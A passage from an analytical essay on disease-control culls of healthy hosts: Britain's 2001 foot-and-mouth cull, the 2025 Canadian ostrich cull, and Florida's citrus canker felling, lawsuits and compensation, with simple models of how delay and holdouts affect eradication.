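The government's chief scientist, David King, and its chief vet, Jim Scudamore, also denied that Phoenix had anything to do with it. But the reasons they gave reporters (Driver 2001, *Relaxation 'to get farmers to help'*) amount to an admission that resistance in general had played a part. King indicated that farmers' opposition had delayed the campaign, and hoped the new rule would win the co-operation of farmers and vets. Scudamore added that resources had been a problem from the start. King expected the change to redirect crews to the neighbouring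 farms that posed a real risk, and said it would not necessarily reduce the number of animals killed.

The epidemic was also shrinking. Vets confirmed only three cases that Thursday, the lowest daily total since 24 February. A general election was likely on 7 June, and King had just predicted that there would be hardly any new cases by then. The automatic cattle cull was becoming less necessary but was still losing votes. Phoenix probably determined the day the ministry relaxed the rule, though the ministry would probably have done so within weeks anyway.

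Roy Anderson, the epidemiologist whose team had pressed for the cull, thought it a little early to relax. Vets confirmed more than 500 further infected farms before the epidemic ended in September, and nobody knows how many of those infections a stricter cattle cull would have prevented. The best evidence that the concession was safe comes from Cumbria. In *Evaluation of the application of veterinary judgement in the pre-emptive cull*, Wingfield, Wroth and colleagues (2004) studied the contiguous culls there from May to September 2001. They found that vets who judged each farm separately had identified and removed the animals at risk of direct infection. One of the researchers, Mansley, was a leading critic of the automatic cull and so not a neutral party.

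### The ostriches of Edgewood

Universal Ostrich Farms is a family business in Edgewood, British Columbia. In early December 2024 it had about 450 ostriches in outdoor pens around a pond. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's decision in *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency* (2025), a large number of wild ducks landed on the farm, and within a week many ostriches had flu-like symptoms. Over three weeks, 25 to 30 died. The owners did not report the deaths, though the law required them to report suspected bird flu.

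On 28 December an anonymous caller alerted the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA), which put the farm under quarantine. Inspectors took samples from two carcasses, and on 31 December both tested positive for bird flu. Forty-one minutes later, an inspector ordered the owners to dispose of every ostrich by 1 February. The inspector had no choice, because the agency's stamping-out policy requires killing all birds with the same likelihood of exposure after one positive test. Staff and equipment moved freely between the farm's open pens, so that meant the whole flock.

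The owners applied for an exemption, arguing that the flock had rare genetics and was valuable for research. A committee considered killing only some of the birds but refused the exemption on 10 January. The last of 69 deaths in the flock came five days later. The owners asked for more tests at the end of the month, and the agency refused that too. From then on, the dispute was over several hundred birds that looked healthy.

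The farm argued that the survivors had recovered and were immune, that ostriches survive bird flu far more often than chickens do, and that the agency had condemned the whole flock after testing only two birds. Animal Justice, a Canadian campaign group, repeatedly called for independent tests. The group adds in *Supreme Court Allows CFIA to Proceed With BC Ostrich Cull* that the virus is endemic in wild birds, so mass culls are unlikely to stop it.

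The agency replied that an ostrich's ability to survive made it more dangerous, because it could shed the virus without looking ill. The birds might also help the virus adapt to mammals. Nearly half of the roughly 900 people known to have caught H5N1 in recent decades had died. Trade was also a concern. A country that stamps out bird flu by culling can regain its disease-free status 28 days after it finishes, but one that does not must wait at least 12 months without a detection. CFIA's November 2025 statement, *Canadian Food Inspection Agency to advance with disease response*, puts Canadian poultry exports at C$1.75 billion.

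The farm was probably right that most of the birds were no longer infectious by the summer, since influenza usually runs its course in days. But the lack of deaths was weak evidence, for the same reason that waiting was a poor test for sheep. The virus can also survive for months in cold, wet ground, and ducks could bring it back. Both sides would have learned more from tests, and the agency's refusal to allow them made it look as if it did not want to know. Even so, clean results might not have saved the flock, because the agency feared that other countries would see an exemption, even for healthy birds, as a failure to apply the international standard.

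The farm lost in every court but gained ten months. The Federal Court suspended the order while it considered the case, then ruled for the agency on 13 May 2025. A Federal Court of Appeal judge suspended the order again in June, and the full panel dismissed the appeal on 21 August. The panel expressed considerable sympathy for the owners but held that its task was to decide whether the agency had acted reasonably on what it knew at the time, so it refused to admit new evidence that the flock was healthy. The judges noted that without the first suspension the ostriches would have been killed months earlier. They said owners could not use such suspensions to get the decision reconsidered, but could still ask the agency to reconsider it.

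Meanwhile, the farm had become a cause. Hundreds of supporters came to Edgewood over a holiday weekend in May, according to the Manitoba Co-operator's *Fine against B.C. ostrich farm dropped on tribunal review*. In a Policy Options article that strongly criticises the farm, Joshua Langston, Shawn Harmon and Janice Graham name among its allies Tamara Lich, a leader of the 2022 truckers' protest against pandemic rules, and Maxime Bernier, leader of the small People's Party of Canada. Robert Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, asked Canada to spare the birds for research. According to the article, some supporters threatened officials with violence.

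Many farmers outside the protest sympathised. In a September poll of Farms.com readers, almost 45 per cent favoured a last-minute suspension of the cull and almost 25 per cent opposed it (*Supreme Court Backs CFIA Ostrich Farm Cull*, Farms.com, 2025). Readers chose whether to answer, so the poll is weak evidence of what farmers in general thought.

The owners also had little to gain from giving in. According to a news report that Amos (2025) reposted, creditors had gone to court to intercept any compensation for the birds. The farm's first lawyers had taken a security interest in the same money to cover unpaid fees. The owners later complained that this gave their lawyers a financial interest in having the flock killed.

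On 22 September 2025 police and agency staff arrived with a search warrant. Police arrested two people from the farm who would not leave the ostrich pen, and later released them. They also charged a man linked to the protest camp with assaulting a 73-year-old woman on a neighbouring property, according to the RCMP (2025), Canada's federal police. *Update on Canadian Food Inspection Agency operations and custody of ostriches* (CFIA, 2025) reports a count of between 300 and 330 ostriches. The original estimate of 450, less 69 known deaths, would have left 381, at least 51 more than the agency counted. The original estimate may have been wrong, but the gap shows how hard it is to be sure that a crew has found every host.

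Two days later a Supreme Court judge suspended the order again. According to the Administrative Law Matters blog post *Staying the Ostrich Cull*, she only kept the birds alive until the court could decide whether to hear the case, without considering whether the farm had a good one. She left the ostriches in the agency's custody. Its staff then had to run a contaminated farm for six weeks, disinfecting all equipment that left the restricted zones, while the transport department closed the airspace overhead to aircraft and drones.

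On 6 November, 310 days after the original order, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Staff herded the birds into an enclosure of hay bales, and that night marksmen shot more than 300 of them, according to the radio station CKOM.

The legal consequences for the owners have been modest so far. The Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency* lists a bill of C$1,050.68 for the agency's costs. In January 2026, Global News reported that a tribunal had upheld a C$10,000 fine for failing to report the sick birds (*Tribunal upholds $10K fine for B.C. ostrich farm*, 2026). The owners said they had suspected a different disease and had tried to reach at least two vets, but the tribunal found them negligent (Medicine Hat News, 2026). In February the tribunal set aside a second C$10,000 fine, for breaking quarantine, on procedural grounds.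 A family next door is suing the agency and the police for occupying their 28 acres during the operation (Lesosky, *Neighbours of B.C. ostrich farm file civil claim against CFIA, RCMP*).

### When governments give way

Having time to mobilise supporters did much to turn these private losses into public causes. British crews that met their target killed neighbouring herds within two days, before anyone could organise. The Boards' other cattle died unnoticed, and Phoenix became famous only because the crew had overlooked her. In Canada, the court cases gave supporters most of a year to find the farm, camp there and recruit politicians. French farmers had less time, but their existing unions could fill a road with tractors in a day.

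It also helped that the public could see a healthy animal, since few people would have campaigned for a calf with blisters on her feet. Officials found it hard to persuade people with arguments about hidden infection and the safety of other herds when a photograph showed her looking well.

What the government stood to lose by giving way seems to explain who won better than the size of the protest does. One family with a calf saw the rule change in three days, while the ostrich farm lost every bird despite the support of hundreds of people and a member of the American cabinet. In Britain cases were falling, the vets were overstretched and an election was near, so the ministry lost little by sparing cattle and made its own work easier. The French government had a vaccine, so it could offer protesters a concession without giving up slaughter. The Canadian agency believed that sparing one flock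 would put the whole country's poultry exports at risk.

The Canadian agency also had to consider how other owners would respond to an exemption for the ostriches. It would have rewarded one owner for holding out, and the owners of any other flock could then have gone to court, kept their birds alive for a few months and asked for the same. The British ministry, by contrast, gave up a general rule, so every cattle farmer could benefit whether or not he had protested.

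## What courts allow and what the state must pay

An owner who sues over a cull can argue that the state has no right to destroy her healthy property, or that it must pay for what it destroys. A judge can reject the first argument and accept the second, in which case the cull goes ahead but costs the state more.

Under eminent domain, an American state can take property the public needs, such as land for a road, but must pay the owner. Under the police power, it can restrict or destroy property that endangers others, often without paying. A healthy tree near a diseased one fits neither description well, because it may be dangerous but probably isn't, and the state fells it largely to protect other people's trees.

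### Cedars and apples

The leading American case is *Miller v. Schoene*, which the Supreme Court decided in February 1928. It concerned cedar rust, a fungus that lives alternately on red cedars and apple trees. The fungus ruins the apple's fruit and leaves but does not reduce the cedar's value. Its spores can travel at least two miles from one species to the other, so an orchard owner's main defence was to have the neighbours' cedars cut down.

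Under a 1914 Virginia law, if ten or more landowners in a district asked in writing, the state entomologist had to look for cedars that could spread rust to an orchard within two miles. He could then order the cedars' owners to fell them. Some owners in Shenandoah County challenged an order to cut down a large number of ornamental cedars. The county court upheld the order and allowed them $100 for removal. They could keep the wood, but they got nothing for the standing trees or for any fall in the value of their land.

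Justice Harlan Stone, writing for the Supreme Court, held that Virginia had to choose between its cedars and its apple trees. Doing nothing would also have been a choice, because it would have let the cedars destroy the orchards. Stone held that a state in that position could sacrifice the property that was worth less to the public. Apple growing had attracted many millions of dollars in investment and employed much of Virginia's population, while cedars had only occasional value as timber. Stone saw no need to decide whether the cedars were a nuisance in the traditional legal sense.

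He treated the felling as a legitimate use of the police power, so the owners had no constitutional right to payment. That reasoning explains why Virginia could fell the trees, but it explains less well why the cedar owners should bear the loss rather than the apple growers. The economist Fischel (2004) attributes the low compensation to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will cover the loss. Presumably an owner who expected the full price for his cedars would have had little reason to clear them himself or to avoid planting more. The argument is much weaker for a Florida homeowner, who could do little to keep windblown bacteria out of her garden.

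Stone described the cedars in the case as infected, but Virginia's highest court had already ruled that officials could destroy a cedar before it became infected. Florida's judges later relied on the case to justify felling healthy citrus trees.

### Pay, or prove necessity

Florida's own courts had given the state less leeway. In *Corneal v. State Plant Board* (1957), which Kamprath discusses at length, growers objected to a campaign against a microscopic worm that attacks citrus roots. Officials were burning healthy trees within about 50 feet of infected ones without paying the growers. The worm moved only about 36 feet a year, so the Florida Supreme Court saw no emergency. It held that the state could destroy property only within the "narrowest limits of actual necessity", unless it chose to pay.

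Under the ruling, a state that pays compensation needs only a reasonable justification, but one that pays nothing must show that the danger is imminent and that it is destroying no more than it has to.

Two later cases about citrus canker left it unclear when payment was due. In 1988 the court held that the state could destroy a nursery's healthy trees but had to pay for them. In 1990 it held that the state owed a commercial nursery nothing for healthy stock within 125 feet of a diseased tree. Neither case involved gardens or a 1,900-foot radius.

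### When the courts stopped the felling

Broward County, six of its municipalities and some residents sued on 27 October 2000 to stop the 1,900-foot policy, according to the Florida District Court of Appeal in *Florida Dept. of Agriculture & Consumer Services v. City of Pompano Beach* (2001). One resident, Carolyn Seligman, testified she had learned of the plan to fell her trees when two men arrived to do it. The department said it had posted an order on her door, and she admitted she might have thrown it away.

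On 17 November the trial judge issued an injunction against felling healthy trees, partly because the department had not followed the state's procedure for making rules. In July 2001 the appeal court ordered him to dismiss the case, because the owners should first have challenged the policy before an administrative judge. They did so, and by August an administrative judge had found the department's rules too vague. The department began formal rule-making, but in March 2002 the legislature made this unnecessary by writing the 1,900-foot distance into law.

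The owners then challenged the new law. After a ten-day hearing in 2002, Judge Fleet declared it unconstitutional and issued a second injunction. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal reversed him on 15 January 2003 in *Florida Dept. of Agriculture and Consumer Services v. Haire*. The Florida Supreme Court upheld the law on 12 February 2004.

Adams, Keenan and colleagues (2007), in *The Legal Basis for Regulatory Control of Invasive Citrus Pests in Florida*, describe two 18-month gaps between 2000 and 2004 in which injunctions prevented the state from felling healthy garden trees. The court records support only part of this. The first gap lasted about 16 months, from November 2000 to March 2002, but the injunction covered only the first eight. After that, the department's own defective rule prevented felling. The second injunction lasted less than a year before the appeal court overturned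 it, so the second gap could have reached 18 months only if felling remained suspended while the owners appealed again. However, a March 2003 headline cited by Kamprath indicates that officials were preparing to fell trees in Orange County.

Neither gap was as long as the two-year pause for research that the Florida Senate describes, which began in March 1998 without any court order. Judges were therefore not responsible for the time that pause gave canker to spread.

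### Searching gardens

Inspectors also needed to get into gardens to find diseased trees. In 2001 a judge in Miami-Dade County refused them a search warrant because he could find no law that authorised one, according to a concurring opinion in the Florida District Court of Appeal's *Florida Department of Agriculture & Consumer Services v. Miami-Dade County* (2001). The appeal court set his order aside. In 2002 the legislature allowed a single warrant to cover an entire county. According to the text published by the Florida Senate, such a warrant could last up to six months, and the department's contractors could carry it out. The judge first had to hear objections from property owners.

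Judge Fleet struck this down too, and barred the department from entering private property anywhere in Florida without a valid warrant. The department tried again with an application covering 7,402 properties in one township. It had already surveyed 2,350 properties there and found infected trees on 47, or 2 per cent. If the same share held for the others, inspectors would have searched about 7,250 properties without canker to find about 150 with it.

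Another judge approved the application, on condition that crews felled only infected trees. Fleet blocked it because he saw no real difference between one warrant for a whole area and 7,402 warrants based on one application. He then refused warrants for 69 properties where laboratory tests had confirmed canker, again partly because the department had combined them in one application. That decision protected trees that everybody agreed were diseased, and it is hard to see how it helped the owners of healthy ones.

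The Fourth District Court of Appeal rejected the department's argument that the emergency made warrants unnecessary. It also held that countywide warrants violated the Fourth Amendment, which requires a warrant to describe the particular place officials will search. But it allowed the department to name many properties in one application and a judge to sign the warrants electronically. The state accepted the ruling on countywide warrants, and the supreme court approved the rest. Adams and colleagues wrongly report that the courts upheld area-wide warrants. The appeal court's compromise later became part of Florida law. Under the *2023 Florida Statutes*, one application can support many "agriculture warrants" if it gives the address or parcel number of every property and all are in the same county.

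Inspectors sometimes entered without a warrant. *Vaughan v. Florida Department Of Agriculture And Consumer Services*, a case in the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal, concerned a Broward owner who refused to let them in. A sheriff's deputy arrested him, and the inspectors entered and turned his trees to mulch. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. When he sued, the trial judge ruled that the individual officials were immune because a statute appeared to authorise their actions.

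### Why the state won in 2004

The homeowners' case before the supreme court depended on *Corneal*. They argued that the state was offering only token sums of $55 or $100 a tree, and only if the legislature set money aside. Without real compensation, they said, the state had to meet the strict test and show that it needed to destroy every tree within 1,900 feet.

In *Haire v. Florida Department of Agriculture & Consumer Services* (2004), the Florida Supreme Court held that the sums in the statute were a minimum. An owner could ask a court for more, and the state would have to pay whatever the court considered full compensation. Because the state would pay, the judges applied a lenient test that asked only whether the 1,900-foot rule was reasonably related to eradicating citrus canker. A published study and almost twenty years of experience with the disease satisfied that test.

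This is also why the court did not settle the dispute over the science. Fleet had heard experts on both sides and found the Miami study unsound. The higher courts held that the decision was not his, because legislators may act on evidence that scientists still dispute. The Fourth District added that the law would have passed even the strict test, because the owners' experts had criticised the study without proposing another way to eradicate the disease. That seems a little unfair to the owners, since they were objecting that nobody had shown the need for so wide a circle, and they could hardly have run a rival study.

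Although the owners had lost their trees, they now had a much stronger claim to compensation. The state had secured the lenient test by accepting that it owed full compensation, so it could not easily argue afterwards that $55 was enough. In *Patchen v. Florida Department of Agriculture* (2005), the supreme court also refused to apply its 1990 nursery ruling to homeowners, because the legislature had already decided that homeowners should receive some payment.

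Kamprath thinks Florida's 1957 decision in *Corneal* was wrong. He would let the state cut down garden trees for a token payment or none, as Virginia did with its cedars. He points out that the judges relied on a 1904 legal treatise and never mentioned *Miller*. But *Miller* sets only a national minimum. A state court can give owners more protection under its own constitution, and Florida's requires "full compensation" when the state takes property.

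### Five class actions

The owners sought compensation through inverse condemnation, a lawsuit for the value of property that a government has taken without formally buying it. Each of five counties had its own class action, in which a few named owners sued for everyone in the same position. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida to pay $11.5 million for cutting citrus trees*, the five suits covered more than 577,000 garden trees.

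A class action works only if one method of valuation suits every member. In Miami-Dade the owners therefore asked only for the cost of replacing each tree and gave up any claim for lost shade, fruit or privacy, the losses that had upset many of them most.

| County | Healthy trees or owners | Result at trial | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broward | 133,720 trees | $11.5 million (2008) | $22 million in the 2018 state budget |
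| Palm Beach | – | $23.6 million, after a retrial | $30 million in the 2018 state budget |
| Lee | 33,957 trees | $13.6 million judgment (2014) | Appeal court upheld an order to pay (2019) |
| Orange | About 60,000 trees | Over $20 million (2014) | $42 million for about 18,000 owners |
| Miami-Dade | 97,302 owners | State won (2017) | Appeal court reversed the ruling (2020) |

Juries disagreed widely about what a tree was worth. The Broward trial ended in May 2008 with an award of about $86 a tree (LexisNexis, *In RE Citrus Canker Litigation*). The Christian Science Monitor puts the extra payment at roughly $34 a tree, after subtracting what the owners had already received. Claims Journal (2014) reports jury awards of almost $345 a tree in Orange County and $9.8 million, or about $289 a tree, in Lee County. The later Lee judgment was larger, presumably because it included interest.

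The Broward jury had heard the state argue that the healthy trees would inevitably have caught canker. Jurors who believed this had a reason to award less, although some jurors called the sum a compromise. The owners' lawyer planned to challenge the judge's decision to allow the argument. If the argument is sound, the state should pay least for the trees closest to an infected one, but no jury varied the payment by distance.

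The state won at trial only in Miami-Dade. After a six-day trial in 2016, the judge took more than a year to rule that the exposed trees were a public nuisance and that the owners had not proved the trees' value. In *Lopez-Brignoni v. Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (2020), the Florida Third District Court of Appeal held that healthy garden trees were not a nuisance and that it had already approved the owners' method of valuing them. It sent the case back to the trial court twenty years after the original lawsuit.

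Kamprath wrote in 2005 that the owners also hoped these suits would make the total so high that the state could no longer afford to fell trees. At Orange County's price, all 577,000 trees would have cost about $200 million before interest, a tenth of the $2 billion that the department expected canker to cost the fresh-fruit trade. If the programme had a good chance of success, it would have been worth paying the full price. In any case, no jury set a price until 2008, more than two years after the programme had ended.

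### Making the state pay its debts

Owners who won a judgment were not guaranteed payment, because Florida law let a state agency pay damages only after the legislature had set aside the funds. If the legislature did not do so, the owners' only remedy was to ask it again.

In April 2017 the Florida House proposed $66 million for Broward, Lee and Palm Beach counties. By May, negotiators meeting in private had dropped Palm Beach and reduced the sum to $37.4 million, according to WGCU News' *Legislature Will Pay Millions For Lost Citrus* (2017). In June, Governor Rick Scott vetoed the money for Lee County. In *Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services v. Dolliver* (2019), the Florida Second District Court of Appeal concluded that Scott had apparently relied on statements by the agriculture commissioner, Adam Putnam, which suggested that the department was still contesting the judgments,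 although they were final.

Citrus Industry (2018) reports that the following March, Scott signed a budget with $52 million for 84,000 residents of Palm Beach and Broward. That came to about $620 each. Lee County's owners got nothing from it and went back to court. The department told the judge that it would be "happy to pay" but could not until the legislature acted. It had asked the legislature for millions for salaries and vehicles, but not for the money to pay the owners.

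The judge ruled that the state could not use the funding law to avoid a constitutional duty. He ordered the department to pay and invited the owners to list department property that the court might seize if the department did not comply. The Second District upheld the ruling in November 2019. The state had in effect conceded this fifteen years earlier, when its lawyers told the supreme court in *Haire* that it still had to pay full compensation even though payment required an appropriation.

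Orange County's tree owners were paid sixteen years after their legal battle began. By then, interest and fees had doubled the jury's award to about $700 a tree, according to The Independent.

### Britain's missing power

British farmers had less reason to sue for money, because the law already entitled them to the value of their animals. Their lawyers argued instead that the contiguous cull of 2001 went beyond the ministry's powers under the Animal Health Act 1981.

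The Act allowed the minister to slaughter animals that had the disease or that he suspected of having it. He could also slaughter those that had been in contact with infected animals, or that appeared to him to have been exposed to infection in some way. The farmers' lawyers argued that sharing a boundary with an infected farm was not evidence of exposure.

The ministry's best argument was that the Act left the judgment to the minister. A virus that travels on the wind, boots and vehicles could easily have reached the farm next door, and he did not have to prove that it had. This reading is fair if the cull was meant to remove hidden infection, but weaker if it was meant to leave the virus with fewer animals to infect. The modellers' 17 per cent was a forecast of later infections, and the Act of 1981 gave no power to kill animals because they might become infected in future.

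Judges ruled for the government in some cases and against it in others. In April 2001 a Scottish court refused to halt the slaughter of sheep at Westerhall Farms in Dumfriesshire under the three-kilometre cull. In June the High Court in London refused to order the slaughter of a pet pig called Grunty and her owner's sheep. The ministry lost two of its four applications to the High Court. These defeats did not make the whole policy illegal, because a judge can refuse an injunction on the facts of one farm, and no higher court ruled on the contiguous cull in general.

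The exposure requirement mattered more outside the courts, where owners could dispute exposure with the local vet. Most of those who disputed a contiguous cull won. Ministers decided to remove the requirement, and Parliament passed the Animal Health Act 2002 in November 2002 after months of resistance in the House of Lords. The Act lets ministers order the slaughter of any animal if they think this will help prevent the spread of foot-and-mouth, even if the animal has not been exposed or has been vaccinated.

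Florida's legislators had solved the same problem a few months earlier by redefining "exposed" as a distance.

### Delay and price

Judges in these cases rarely denied that a government may destroy healthy hosts to stop a disease. They permanently barred countywide warrants in Florida and saved some herds in Britain, but otherwise they mostly delayed the destruction or made the state pay more for it. Canadian courts, for example, delayed the cull of the ostriches at Edgewood for months before letting it proceed.

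A temporary injunction can damage a campaign as much as a permanent ban on destroying hosts if the disease spreads while the injunction is in force. Judges have good reason to grant one, because nobody can restore a felled tree or a slaughtered herd if the owner later wins. But the injunction puts other owners at risk of infection, and they are usually not in court to object.

Full payment could reduce the need for such orders, since an owner who expects a fair price has less reason to fight. In Florida, while the crews were working, the department offered $55 or $100 for trees that an Orange County jury later valued at $345. The state eventually paid many owners several times its original offer, but too late to win their cooperation.

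## Whether resistance turned eradication into endemic management

Florida gave up trying to eradicate citrus canker in January 2006, 23 months after its supreme court had ruled against homeowners and upheld the felling of healthy trees. The homeowners' lawsuits could still have ended the programme by delaying the felling, because the damage from a delay may appear only years later. But hurricanes, a shortage of money and a revolt by the citrus growers could also explain the failure.

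### What a delay costs

If an outbreak doubles every T months, a delay of D months multiplies it by

2^(D/T).

If canker doubled every eight months, an eight-month injunction would double the number of infected trees, and a sixteen-month gap in felling would quadruple it. If canker doubled every four months, the same delays would multiply that number by four and sixteen. These estimates overstate the harm when some control continues, as in Florida, where the two main injunctions protected healthy trees but crews could still fell diseased ones.

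A larger outbreak is also much harder to end. When Cunniffe and colleagues simulated an outbreak that began with two infected trees among a suburb's 2,000, the best felling radius kept the typical loss to 132 trees. When it began with 50 infected trees scattered at random, the suburb lost about 1,600 even with the best radius. An outbreak needs fewer than five doublings to grow from two trees to 50.

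They also found that delays affecting every tree did more harm than scattered failures to find diseased ones. The inspectors' detection rate could fall a long way before losses rose much, because they needed to spot only one diseased tree in a cluster for crews to fell everything around it. Much smaller increases in the time between inspections, or between inspection and felling, made the outcome worse. A court order that stops work across a whole county resembles a delay affecting every tree. A householder who locks her gate is more like a failure to detect one diseased tree, although inspectors can find a missed tree on their next visit and may never see hers.

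### How many holdouts a campaign can survive

Suppose that an infected host causes Rc new infections on average where owners cooperate, and R₀ where they refuse all control. If a share h of infected hosts belongs to holdouts, the average for the whole outbreak is

R = (1 − h)Rc + hR₀.

The campaign fails once R exceeds 1, which happens when h is greater than

(1 − Rc) / (R₀ − Rc).

With R₀ at 3 and Rc at 0.5, the limit is 0.5/2.5, or 20 per cent. Holdouts do harm well below that limit, as the total number of infections starting from 100 infected hosts makes clear:

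| Share of holdouts | R | Total infections, including the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 400 |
| 15% | 0.875 | 800 |
| 20% | 1 | No limit |
| 30% | 1.25 | No limit |

How much refusal a campaign can tolerate depends mostly on how well it works where owners cooperate. If Rc, the average number of new infections each infection causes under those conditions, is 0.9, the campaign can fail because about 5 per cent of owners refuse. If Rc is above 1, it fails even when everybody cooperates. Britain eradicated foot-and-mouth although about a seventh of the neighbouring farms marked for culling kept their animals, so its campaign could evidently tolerate some refusal by the time the epidemic was shrinking in 2001.

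The formula assumes that holdouts are scattered evenly. They do more harm when they live close together, because most infections travel only a short way. Suppose that 10 per cent of owners refuse, all in one district, and that four-fifths of new infections land in the same district as their source. Each infected tree there then infects an average of 2.4 others in the district and 0.6 on the land of cooperating neighbours outside it. The outbreak in the district keeps growing whatever happens elsewhere. Such clusters are probably common, because neighbours are likely to share lawyers, local newspapers and opinions.

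The share of holdouts can also change during a campaign. *What makes or breaks a campaign to stop an invading plant pathogen?* (Milne, Gottwald and colleagues, 2020) models this for citrus greening, an incurable disease that small insects called psyllids carry from tree to tree. A grower who sprays alone gets little protection, because psyllids fly in from neighbouring orchards. In the model, each grower joins a joint spraying scheme if he thinks both that his orchard is at risk and that joint spraying works. Other growers, visiting advisers and the health of his own trees influence these beliefs. Once he sees disease in his orchard, he is certain of the risk, but if it keeps spreading after he joins, he loses trust in spraying.

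The 209,952 simulations generally ended in one of two ways. In the successes, disease alarmed the growers, enough of them joined the scheme, and the number of infected orchards levelled off. In the failures, the first growers to join dropped out when their orchards became infected anyway, and most orchards then caught the disease. The most important factors were how often growers sprayed and how many psyllids each spray killed. Among the human factors, frequent advice and initial trust in the scheme mattered most. Initial trust explained about 160 times as much of the variation in infection as initial fear of the disease, because growers who were not afraid at first soon became afraid when they saw sick trees.

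Milne and colleagues left out the cost of spraying and relied on experts' guesses about how growers influence one another. The growers in their model also had crops to lose, unlike most Florida householders. Still, the model shows how an ineffective campaign can lead people to refuse to take part, and it casts doubt on publicity that mainly tries to frighten them. In *How growers make decisions impacts plant disease control*, Murray-Watson, Hamelin and Cunniffe (2022) found that fear could even discourage disease control. In their model of a cassava disease, growers who overestimated the risk of infection were less likely to keep using clean planting material.

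*Weakest-link control of invasive species* (2018) models plant nurseries facing an outbreak as players in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating benefits a player only if the others cooperate too. It assumes the nurseries are unlikely to cooperate on their own and examines how large a payment would change that.

### Florida before the hurricanes

Resistance slowed the felling in Florida. Homeowners' opposition led to a pause for research that began in March 1998. The Florida Senate reports that the agriculture department ordered the pause, while the National Research Council writes that a judge did. During the pause, canker appeared at new sites in the south-west of the state.

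The pause lasted two years, and injunctions and the department's defective regulation later protected healthy garden trees for about two more. So in much of the infected area, crews could not fell these trees for around four of the six years before the state's victory in February 2004.

Crews could have felled many trees in that time. According to Long (2006), in *Canker workers being laid off*, they were at one point felling 5,000 a day. At that rate, felling every garden tree the programme ever destroyed would have taken about 170 working days, although inspectors would first have had to find the diseased trees.

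Many growers believe that homeowners' legal challenges kept the state from eradicating canker, according to *Storms spread disease too far, state concludes* (Long, Caputo and Driscoll, 2006). Nat Roberts, who managed a grove near Loxahatchee in south Florida, said the state had been within weeks of eradication when the challenges stopped it. State officials also said they had been on the verge of success when the hurricanes came.

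Nobody could have known that eradication was so close, and Florida had already wrongly declared canker eradicated in 1994. The lawsuits had given the disease time to spread, but it is easier to believe the more modest claim that it had not yet escaped across the state before the 2004 hurricane season. State officials told Christensen that until then canker was still mainly in Miami-Dade, Broward and Palm Beach counties, far from most of the commercial groves.

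### Two hurricane seasons

Three hurricanes and a tropical storm crossed Florida in 2004, within months of the court ruling. They spread the bacteria far beyond the known infections, and authorities then counted 80,000 acres of affected commercial citrus. Crews were soon removing 120,000 trees a week. But when Hurricane Wilma struck in October 2005, the trees on 32,000 of those acres were still standing. At about 130 trees an acre, clearing them at that rate would have taken another eight months.

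This backlog arose because the crews could not keep up with the number of trees that the storms had exposed. The trees stood in commercial groves, so homeowners can hardly have caused the delay, and most of the industry still supported the programme.

After Wilma, officials estimated that the 1,900-foot rule would require destroying another 168,000 to 220,000 acres, which could be a quarter or more of the state's commercial citrus. At 120,000 trees a week, that would have taken three and a half to four and a half years, with a new hurricane season every summer. Bronson, the state's agriculture commissioner, said that the disease was "leapfrogging in miles, not in hundreds of yards", so destroying trees within 1,900 feet could not contain it. In the holdout formula, Rc was probably now above 1, so the campaign would have failed even if every owner had consented.

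The programme's annual budget had also grown, from $10 million in 1996 to $145 million in 2000. State officials now thought that clearing the groves infected after Wilma would cost $1.7 billion, almost fifty times the regular federal appropriation of $36 million a year. That was more than the value of a year's citrus crop, about $1.2 billion, and not far short of the $2 billion that the department had once expected canker to cost the fresh-fruit trade.

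### The growers change sides

Homeowners brought most of the lawsuits, but growers lost far more trees. Christensen puts the losses at about 850,000 garden trees and 10.6 million commercial ones. A month earlier, Long and colleagues had reported 847,515 garden trees and 11.5 million commercial ones. The two commercial figures differ by roughly the number of garden trees, so 11.5 million may be the total for both kinds.

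A laboratory paper, *Loop-Mediated Isothermal Amplification Assay for the Detection of Citrus Canker*, gives a much lower figure, 1.56 million commercial trees. This is probably an early or partial count, because crews cleared about 48,000 acres, or about six million trees, between the 2004 storms and October 2005 alone. If Christensen's figures are right, growers lost about twelve trees for every one that homeowners lost.

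The industry had accepted these losses because it expected to save the rest of its trees. In December 2005 federal officials told its leaders how much more they would have to destroy, and said that eradication was no longer feasible anyway. Marty McKenna, president of the state's largest growers' organisation, said it had become obvious after Wilma that the programme was "more of a threat to the industry than canker".

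Two Polk County growers sued the state that month, as homeowners had before them, challenging its right to destroy their property without compensation, according to the Associated Press' *1,900-feet canker rule under review by state* (2006). Other growers asked for a less restrictive rule. Doug Lockwood, a lawyer for several grove owners, told Christensen that the state and federal departments came under "tremendous pressure" to change course. But some growers whose groves were still free of canker wanted eradication to continue.

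This resembles the failures in Milne and colleagues' model, where growers abandon a scheme after disease reaches their orchards despite it. But Florida's growers also had a financial motive that the model leaves out. About 90 per cent of the state's citrus went into juice, where blemishes on the fruit don't show. Canker would still make some fruit drop early, but juice growers could sell the rest if the state didn't burn their trees.

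In September 2005, workers for Ellis Hunt, whose family company grew citrus on about 5,000 acres, found canker on about 15 trees at Lake Wales, in central Florida. A crew burned those trees in October, but the eradication programme ended before the crew removed the exposed trees around them. Hunt told The Produce News, in *For Florida agency, canker eradication program not easy to relinquish*, that he was happy his own trees had escaped but sorry that the state had not finished the job before the storms.

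### What ended the programme

On 11 January 2006, Bronson announced that the US Department of Agriculture would no longer pay for eradication. A panel of department scientists and outside experts had concluded that canker was now too widespread to eliminate. The 1,900-foot law remained in force, but the state could not carry it out without federal money. Crews stopped work in residential areas on 16 February, and in May the Florida House of Representatives voted to repeal the law.

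The immediate cause was therefore the loss of federal money. Christensen argues that the growers, rather than the hurricanes, caused this loss. They did lobby for a change, and the state's deputy agriculture commissioner said that the decision was "taken out of our hands". But the growers had supported the programme for a decade and turned against it only after the storms had made it ruinous. They may have hastened a decision that the cost and the experts' advice already made likely. The two influences are hard to separate because the industry heard that advice and began to lobby within the same few weeks.

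By then, homeowners were no longer stopping the felling. Crews had destroyed millions of trees within 1,900 feet of confirmed infections since the 2004 court ruling, according to The Produce News. Most of the homeowners' remaining lawsuits were about compensation.

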